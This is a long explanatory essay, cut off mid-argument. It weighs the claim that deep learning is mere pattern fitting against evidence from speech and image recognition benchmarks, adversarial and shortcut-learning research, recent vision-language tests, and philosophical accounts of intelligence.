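# Speech and image recognition, genuine intelligence, and whether deep learning is reaching a plateau

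## The argument and the systems it is about

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs out of neural networks, which are large collections of simple calculations arranged in layers. Engineers give a network examples, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers inside it until the errors shrink, so nobody writes the rules it follows. The method became famous in the 2010s for recognising speech and images, and it has since produced language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Researchers have disagreed throughout about whether the results count as intelligence and how much further the method can go.

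In *Is there intelligence in artificial intelligence?* (2021), Dessalles, who works at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, took the sceptical view that a neural network is "nothing more than a matching machine". He had in mind a 2012 network that matched pictures of horses, boats and mushrooms with words. He described this as learning almost by heart, which he thought was a small part of intelligence at best, and he put GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in the same class.

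Better-known critics had said similar things in 2018. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also founded a machine-learning company, described deep learning in *Deep Learning* (2018) as essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns and suspected that it was approaching a wall. *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), in Quanta Magazine, quotes Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, as saying that "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He added that he was very impressed, since nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), a reprint of a 2018 newspaper essay, that current programs did not understand their inputs or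 outputs in any humanlike way, and that bigger networks and more data alone were unlikely to change that. "Better classifiers just aren't enough", wrote a former speech-recognition engineer who endorsed her essay on Andrew Gelman's blog.

Two of these critics have since shifted their views. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that language models had made him reconsider part of his case, though he still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she "never would've dreamed" training on human language and images could lead this far. She still thinks the systems learn and reason very differently from people.

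People still make the argument. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* called the work of the most advanced systems essentially an advanced form of curve fitting, and noted that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 kept to the frameworks and architectures of earlier language models. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun, another Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, rejects the idea that making language models larger will lead to human-level AI. New Savanna (2026) relayed a social-media post that attributes much the same view to Pearl.

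### Training a neural network

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the result on, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights, also called parameters, are the network's adjustable numbers. Units in the first layer work on the input, those in the next layer work on the first layer's results, and so on to an output layer that encodes the decision. "Deep" means only that there are many layers between input and output. I'MTech's *Why are they called "neural networks"?* recounts that McCulloch and Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in the 1940s and that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised a procedure for learning its weights in the 1950s.

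Training starts from weights set at random. Suppose the first example is a photograph of a mushroom with the label "mushroom", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.20. A common error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would give an error of zero. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards from the output layer and calculates, for every weight in the network, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

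new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.01. After the step, the network might give "mushroom" a probability of 0.25, and the error would be 1.39. Gradient descent repeats this step millions of times with other photographs, in practice using a batch of them at once. The procedure needs examples that can be written as numbers and an error that can be calculated, so the examples don't have to be pictures.

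After training, engineers test the network on examples that were not in its training data. Success on these is called generalisation, and most of the dispute about deep learning is about how far networks can generalise.

### One photograph, one spoken sentence

In this argument, recognisers are systems that engineers train only to turn sound or images into labels or text.

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012 took in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The early layers of such a network are convolutional, meaning they apply one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a circle at the top left produces the same response as one at the bottom right. Through training, and without a programmer choosing the features,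 some units come to respond to simple features such as horizontal lines, and units in later layers respond to combinations of these. The final layer has one unit for each of 1,000 labels, and a formula converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program outputs the label with the highest probability.

Speech takes more steps, because a recording does not show where one letter or word stops and the next begins. Mitchell, for example, dictated "The bareheaded man needed a hat" to her phone. Three seconds of sound might arrive as 48,000 measurements of air pressure. In one common design, the software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, one every hundredth of a second, and measures each slice's energy in about 80 bands of pitch. The result is in effect a picture, 300 slices wide and 80 bands high. For each slice, the network produces a probability for each letter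 and for "nothing new". A further step merges the repeats, so h-h-a-a-t becomes "hat".

Several spellings are usually still possible after this step. A search then ranks them by how well they fit the sound and how often their words occur together in ordinary text. The engineer on Andrew Gelman's blog traces this kind of statistic to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper. "Bareheaded" and "bear headed" sound alike, so the choice between them depends on the word statistics, and Mitchell's phone printed "bear headed". Many newer recognisers do all of this inside a single network that outputs text directly, though their makers still typically train them on recordings paired with transcripts.

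Marcus uses the neutral word "mapping" for what both kinds of recogniser learn. Image recognisers learn a mapping from images to labels, and speech recognisers learn one from speech sounds to words or parts of words.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010, a yearly contest used part of it as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. According to lecture slides by Dessalles (2019), contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The programs then labelled new photographs. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the program's five best guesses did not include the right label.

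Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The gap was startling because entrants were used to small gains. The runner-up relied on image features that people had designed. The winning network had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, and its makers trained it in under a week on two video-game graphics cards. They also expanded their training data with shifted and mirrored versions of each picture and with changes in brightness.

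The idea of training many-layered networks predated 2012. Marcus credits the breakthrough partly to growth in computing power and data, which made the idea practical for the first time. Within a few years deep learning had become the dominant method in image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. By 2017, the contest's last year, the winning entry's error rate was below 3%.

### The same procedure on a different task

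A language model trains on text instead of photographs. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts the next token from a sequence of them. Given "The bareheaded man needed a", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands or more. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, "hat". The error is again the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that answer, and back-propagation and gradient descent adjust the weights just as they do for mushrooms. Nobody has to label anything, so almost any text can be used. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

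This first and broadest stage, pre-training, is the one done at large scale. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the image network of 2012. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. In the interview Xataka reports, LeCun gives a typical figure of about 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. He estimates that a person reading twelve hours a day would need some 400,000 years to read them all.

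The training that follows pre-training has no close counterpart in the two recognisers above. Developers train the model further on sample answers, and then by reinforcement. In reinforcement, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or an automatic check scores them, and further small corrections to the weights make the high-scoring attempts more probable. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The corrections still run through back-propagation, but they now depend on whether an attempt worked rather than on whether a guess matched an existing text. This change seems a larger departure from image labelling than the switch from pixels to words.

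### The argument in six statements

The critics do not set their case out in steps, and none of them need accept every line of what follows. Put together, though, their remarks make an argument with this shape:

1. Speech and image recognisers fit statistical patterns.
2. Fitting statistical patterns is not genuine intelligence.
3. Engineers build today's general systems by the same methods.
4. So today's general systems lack genuine intelligence too.
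5. Progress from these methods is levelling off.
6. So advanced AI is not near.

As a description of training, (1) is hard to dispute, and Marcus and Pearl say little more than the textbooks do. But Marcus himself grants that, given infinite data, a deep network could in principle represent any finite deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs. If so, the word "pattern" by itself sets almost no limit on what a network can do. Since real data are always finite, what matters is which mappings training finds from them, and Marcus's objections are about this.

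Premise (2) depends largely on the word "genuine", for which Dessalles has a demanding standard. In I'MTech's *The unintelligence of artificial intelligence*, he says that to be truly intelligent, AI will have to go beyond classification and reproduce human cognitive mechanisms rather than mime them. Someone who judges intelligence by performance could agree with him about every fact and still reject the premise.

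The training procedure supports (3) for pre-training, but (3) is less accurate for the finished product. A general system today is usually a language model inside a layer of ordinary software, called a harness, which feeds it information, carries out the commands it generates and checks its output. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Marcus says that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and declining to admit it. The columnist rejects the charge of concealment because the companies publish articles about their harnesses. The column also cites a university estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop. The model is not part of that code, so the percentage does not show how much of the system's ability comes from the model and how much from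 the harness. If Marcus is right, (3) holds only for the model at the core, which comes from deep learning, while the whole system is a hybrid of the kind he has long recommended. A sceptic can then still say that the core lacks intelligence, but cannot conclude from that alone that the whole system does.

Even if the first three statements are true, (4) follows only if the shortcomings of recognisers come from the method and not from the narrow task of labelling. TechRadar assumes this in its remark about unchanged architectures.

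The claim that progress is levelling off, (5), is separate and needs separate evidence. Chess programs kept getting stronger for decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but few people credit them with understanding anything, so a method can keep improving without being intelligent. An intelligent system can also stop improving. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, and nobody concludes that people don't think. A puzzle that a model fails for revealing reasons therefore bears only on (4), and a flattening curve of test scores bears only on (5).

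Neither (4) nor (5) is enough to establish (6) on its own. The step from (4) holds only if advanced AI has to be genuinely intelligent, which it does not if advanced AI is defined by the ability to do most paid work. The step from (5) holds only if progress levels off below the level in question and no other method arrives in the meantime. The engineer on Andrew Gelman's blog included this last condition in 2018, when he wrote that human-level general AI would not come within a decade "without a major breakthrough".

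## What speech and image recognisers do well and where they fail

Premise (1), that recognisers fit statistical patterns, does not specify which patterns a network learns. A program that responds to the outline of a cow and one that responds to green pasture can get the same score on ordinary farm photographs. Only an unusual picture, such as a cow on a beach, reveals the difference. Researchers began running tests of this kind around 2013, during the same years that recognisers caught up with people on the standard benchmarks.

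### Human parity on telephone calls

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of edits that separates them:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Mitchell's phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". That is one substitution ("bear" for "bareheaded") and one insertion ("headed") in a six-word sentence, so the error rate is 2/6, or 33%. If the phone had printed "The bareheaded man needed a cat", the error rate would have been 17%, although this mistake changes the meaning far more.

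Switchboard is a collection of American telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Speech researchers began using it as a benchmark in the 1990s. A companion set, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The Switchboard test has about 21,000 words, so the system made about twenty fewer errors on it than the transcribers did.

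The human figures come from transcribers working at their normal pace. Microsoft added the test calls, without comment, to one of the weekly batches of recordings it sent to an outside transcription company, where one person typed and another corrected. The transcribers and the system mostly got the same short words wrong. The large exception was confusion between "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to go on, and "uh-huh", which invites the other person to go on. On Switchboard, the system put a word like "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation 29 times, and the transcribers did so 4 times. Xiong and colleagues suspected that inconsistent training transcripts caused this.

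Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought that an error rate of 5.9% looked high for people. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three transcribers listen to the recordings three or four times and a fourth check the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, while IBM's system had 5.5% and 10.3%. The system beat one of the three transcribers on Switchboard, who had 5.6% after checking, and did worse than all of them on CallHome.

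The system came close to human accuracy on Switchboard, the test set whose calls were most like those it had trained on. The best human transcriber's error rate was a third higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the system's was nearly twice as high. Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that almost all the training calls resembled Switchboard.

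Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017, the same as that of IBM's best human transcriber. Michael Picheny, one of the IBM researchers, gave a 2018 talk on the remaining problems. Language Log's *All problems are not solved* reprints his summary, which lists accents, noise and echo, speaking style, unfamiliar subject matter and handling many languages.

### The human score on ImageNet

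The human baseline on ImageNet comes mostly from one person. Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe an annotator who practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second annotator, who practised less, had an error of 12%. A neural network built by He, Zhang, Ren and colleagues at Microsoft had an error of 4.94%, lower than either annotator's (*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, 2015).

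Many of the human mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between the 120 breeds of dog among the 1,000 labels. A network trained on about 1,200 pictures of each breed has an advantage there over someone who has just learned the list. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

### Altered pixels and borrowed textures

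In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) kept a trained network's weights fixed and adjusted the picture instead, searching for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The network labelled altered pictures of a school bus and a dog "ostrich", though to a person they looked the same as the originals. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Networks with different layers or different training data also mislabelled many of them.

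Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a quick recipe for them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

new pixel value = old pixel value + ε × sign(change in error per unit change in the pixel value)

Back-propagation already calculates how the error changes with each weight, and it can do the same for each pixel. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% probability. After a pixel change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% probability.

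Their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a unit adds up n weighted inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. With the 150,528 inputs of the 2012 network, an ε of 0.007 and a made-up m of 0.01, the rise is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, easily enough to change a decision. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically shift the total by less than 0.03. This is why networks that cope with grainy photographs can still fail on carefully altered ones.

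Adversarial examples show that a network's decision depends on something people do not notice, but they do not show what it is. Geirhos, Rubisch, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested one candidate, texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software to give the outline of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, so that each picture had two defensible labels. When people gave one of the two labels, they chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose the shape 22% of the time and the texture otherwise.

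Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the surfaces in the ImageNet training pictures with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, classified images by shape 81% of the time. The network's design therefore did not prevent it from using shape. It had relied on texture because texture was enough to label ordinary ImageNet pictures.

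### New photographs and new speakers

Other researchers tested networks on new, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 of them, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the best ones had not merely been tuned to the old test. Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new photographs were harder than intended. Their correction explained all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop, so the experiment alone is weak evidence of a deep flaw.

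For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo, Alverio and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. A chair might lie on its side on a bed, where most people would still recognise it as a chair. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

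Speech recognisers can make more errors when a speaker's way of talking is unfamiliar. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues (2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the excerpts for length and for the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. When they compared short phrases in which speakers from both groups had used the same words, the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so the problem lay largely in matching sounds to words, not in vocabulary or grammar. Region may have contributed, since the white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers were from the eastern United States.

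### Shortcuts, and patterns that people cannot see

Geirhos, Jacobsen, Michaelis and colleagues (2020) proposed a common explanation for such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Training reinforces the use of any feature that lowers the error. If an easy feature and the intended one both predict the label in the training data, nothing favours the intended one. An ordinary test set comes from the same source and contains the same coincidences, so the score stays high until the model is tested on data where the easy feature no longer predicts the label.

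Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from different hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another. A network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. Recognising the hospital was therefore a good way to guess the diagnosis, but it was useless at a new hospital.

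The metal marker is a shortcut in the strict sense, because it has nothing to do with lungs. Elephant skin is different, since elephants really do have it. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) extended this point to adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treated a feature f as a number calculated from a picture x, wrote the right label y as +1 or −1, and separated two properties:

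useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average stays above zero even after the worst permitted small change to every x

A feature can help a network label pictures correctly even if slight changes to a picture can disrupt it. To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "ship" and frogs marked "truck". A new network trained only on this collection still labelled 63% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The patterns that made the first network answer "ship", though invisible to people, must therefore also occur in photographs of real ships.

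Preetum Nakkiran responded in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by making altered pictures from which a new network learned nothing useful, so the explanation does not cover every case. Altered pictures can also affect people's judgements. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar, Cheung and colleagues showed such pictures to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second and found that the alterations shifted their answers.

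This makes premise (1) true in a weaker sense than critics often intend. Some of the patterns a network uses are accidents of a dataset, but others are real regularities that people don't use.

### What broader training data changed

Several of these gaps shrank once developers trained on larger and more varied collections. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google's very large image network chose shape over texture 87% of the time, much closer to the human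 96%.

Speech recognisers improved in a similar way. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. On clearly read audiobooks, its word error rate was 2.7%, the same as that of an older system trained on audiobooks. On the collection that Koenecke and colleagues used for their Black speakers, the older system's error rate was 35.6% and Whisper's was 16.2%. That is a large improvement for those speakers, but it doesn't show that the difference between Black and white speakers has gone.

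Varied data may produce such gains by breaking up coincidences and leaving the network with better features, or simply by including more pictures like those in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer, Rusak and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy stayed high after the pictures most similar to the tests were removed from training data like CLIP's. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by much of the same group, reports that when all drawings, paintings and other non-photographic pictures were removed, accuracy on pictures in those styles dropped sharply. Both explanations seem to be partly right. The networks cope with new examples of a style they have trained on, but do much less well with a style missing from the training data.

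Adversarial examples have been harder to overcome. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer, Parasyris and colleagues (2024) trained networks to resist them and set a record accuracy of 74% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. People scored about 90% on such pictures, so a gap remained after a decade of work, even though the benchmark has only ten labels.

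### Speech tests in 2025 and 2026

Current recognisers are very good at clear, prepared speech. NVIDIA's model card for Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a recogniser released in 2025, gives a word error rate of about 1.6% on read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings. The audiobook figure leaves little room for improvement. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) argues that low error rates on the standard tests increasingly reflect saturation, meaning the tests no longer separate good systems from better ones. It instead tests recognisers on overlapping voices, distant microphones, dialects and specialist vocabulary.

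Test material may still be familiar to a recogniser from its training, and this has become harder to check. In 2017 anyone could see which Switchboard speakers were in the training data, but the makers of today's large recognisers often do not publish what they trained on. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) therefore presents new recordings, made only for testing, of unscripted, role-played calls in fourteen English accents. The calls are long and contain false starts, corrections and names, which are rare in public benchmarks built from short clips of prepared speech.

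A real caller may have an accent, be upset and be standing in a noisy street all at once, while older tests usually varied one of these at a time. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests 40 speech recognition models on four collections that combine accent, emotion, conversation and background noise. Eight years after Picheny's talk, researchers are still building new tests for several items on his list.

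### Counting blocks and following lines

Most machine vision research now concerns vision-language models, which are language models that also take pictures as input. Software cuts a picture into small patches, a network converts the patches into visual tokens, and the language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question. Researchers can ask such a system any question about a picture, so they can test more than its ability to label pictures.

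*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual questions that need little language or knowledge. In one, the task is to match a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins by following three tangled lines. Others involve counting stacked blocks, finding two identical figures or matching an object to its shadow. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. No model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, while the adults made no mistakes.

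Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children. Gemini did slightly better than the three-year-olds and about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four answers, and all the children came from one school, so this comparison is much less reliable than the one with adults.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models lose detail when they convert shapes into words. In the bins puzzle, Gemini described the route of each line in sentences and switched lines at a crossing. But image-generating models also did poorly when the researchers asked them to mark the solution on the picture. The best scored 18.3% on a related set of questions, and none solved any mazes.

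Scores rose quickly once models could manipulate the pictures. In July, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a comparison on its product site (Kimi, 2026) in which models could write and run Python programs, for example to crop an image or measure its pixels. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.5% on BabyVision, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7%. These figures come from Moonshot itself, and they compare models that had tools with adults who did not.

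*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's own performance from the help it gets from tools. Kimi K3 scored 55.1% on BabyVision without tools. It scored 95.3% on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with diagrams. The paper's method chooses a size for the whole picture based on how much fine detail it contains, then lets the model zoom in while keeping the full picture available. It requires no further training.

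| System and setting | BabyVision | MathVision | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, no tools | 49.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, no tools | 55.1% | 95.3% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, picture resized | 74.1% | 95.7% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, picture resized, with zooming | 80.8% | 96.0% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, with Python | 85.7% | 97.8% | Kimi |
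| Claude Fable 5, with Python | 90.5% | 98.6% | Kimi |
| Adults | 94.1% | – | Chen and colleagues |

Resizing adds no information to a picture, yet it accounts for 19 of the points Kimi K3 gained. Much of the original failure must therefore come from how the picture enters the model. Zhan and colleagues traced the information inside a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They gave it strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten visual tokens. With fewer than ten objects, the model counted correctly at least 93% of the time. With exactly ten it was right 27% of the time, and with more than ten it was never right. A simple classifier trained on the visual tokens recovered the correct number in every case.

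Zhan and colleagues conclude that the count is present in the tokens and that the language model fails to retrieve it. But the classifier had an easier task. It chose from only seven answers and might have used the total area of the objects, while the model had to produce an exact number. The experiment shows that the tokens carry information about quantity, but not that they contain a count in a form that a language model could easily use.

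These systems also rely on shortcuts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) altered familiar pictures, such as by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo. Leading models counted correctly only 17% of the time on average and tended to give the usual number. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, four newer models scored between 43% and 62% on this benchmark without tools, and between 60% and 89% when they could resize and zoom in on the images. The gap is narrowing here as well, but models can still answer based on how an object usually looks rather than what the picture shows.

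Kimi K3 does better at competition mathematics than at following a line through a tangle, which fits poorly with the common view that perception is the easy part of AI and reasoning is what remains. It is consistent with Moravec's paradox, the old observation that a small child's perception is harder to engineer than an adult's calculations. The two percentages don't measure difficulty on the same scale, and MathVision has been public since 2024, so similar problems may well have been in the training data. Even so, an adult with no mathematical training would fail many of the MathVision problems and pass most of BabyVision.

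Engineers solved image labelling in the 2010s, but labelling is only one part of seeing. Looking and reasoning are also hard to separate in current models. With resizing and zooming in place, Zhan and colleagues raised Kimi K3's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, and its BabyVision score rose from 58% to 81%.

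## What "genuine intelligence" could mean

Premise (2) is that fitting statistical patterns is not genuine intelligence. People can agree about every experiment on recognisers and still disagree about this, because they mean different things by "intelligence". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a somewhat different definition of the word in a 1986 survey.

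The proposals that matter most for AI differ in what counts as evidence of intelligence. All of them include what a system does, but some also include what goes on inside it or how efficiently it learns.

### What a system does

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" and quickly replaces it. Turing wrote that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words, one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In his substitute, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the computer passes. Turing meant passing to be a sufficient sign of intelligence, but a machine that fails might still be intelligent.

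The result depends partly on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so the sentence "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. One judge made the opposite mistake, taking a human contestant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

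That story comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a measure without a judge. They condensed dozens of published definitions into one, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a series of coin tosses to guess. Their formula is:

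intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so the total never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

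Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An all-rounder with rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would score about 0.088, nearly ninety times as much.

This is why Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue very low. They place it below a simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They are also unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might outscore it across all possible environments.

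The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because different weights can rank the same agents in a different order.

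The definition is also hard to turn into a usable test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. So although the formula is exact, researchers cannot simply apply it to a language model to get a score.

### What goes on inside

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, objected that a system can behave correctly without understanding anything. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man finds the same shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it lists in reply and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them.

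A computer running the same program does no more than the man does. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, the property of thoughts being about something.

The best-known response, the systems reply, holds that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, not to the man alone. Searle argued that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

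John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not persuaded by Searle's Chinese room argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but said that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. A computer can likewise run two programs at once, only one of which plays chess.

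McCarthy's answer seems to block Searle's inference, since the man's ignorance does not prove that nothing in the room understands. But the answer doesn't show that anything in the room does understand, and McCarthy's "certain other conditions" leave most of that question open.

Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, he limited thinking to machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". His objection applies to any program, however well it performs and whatever method it uses, so in his view a hand-written chess program, an image classifier and a reasoning model all lack understanding for the same reason. If Searle is right, general systems lack understanding because they are programs, not because they fit patterns.

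The philosopher Ned Block's objection is closer to premise (2), because it concerns how a machine produces its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that start with those three lines, and so on.

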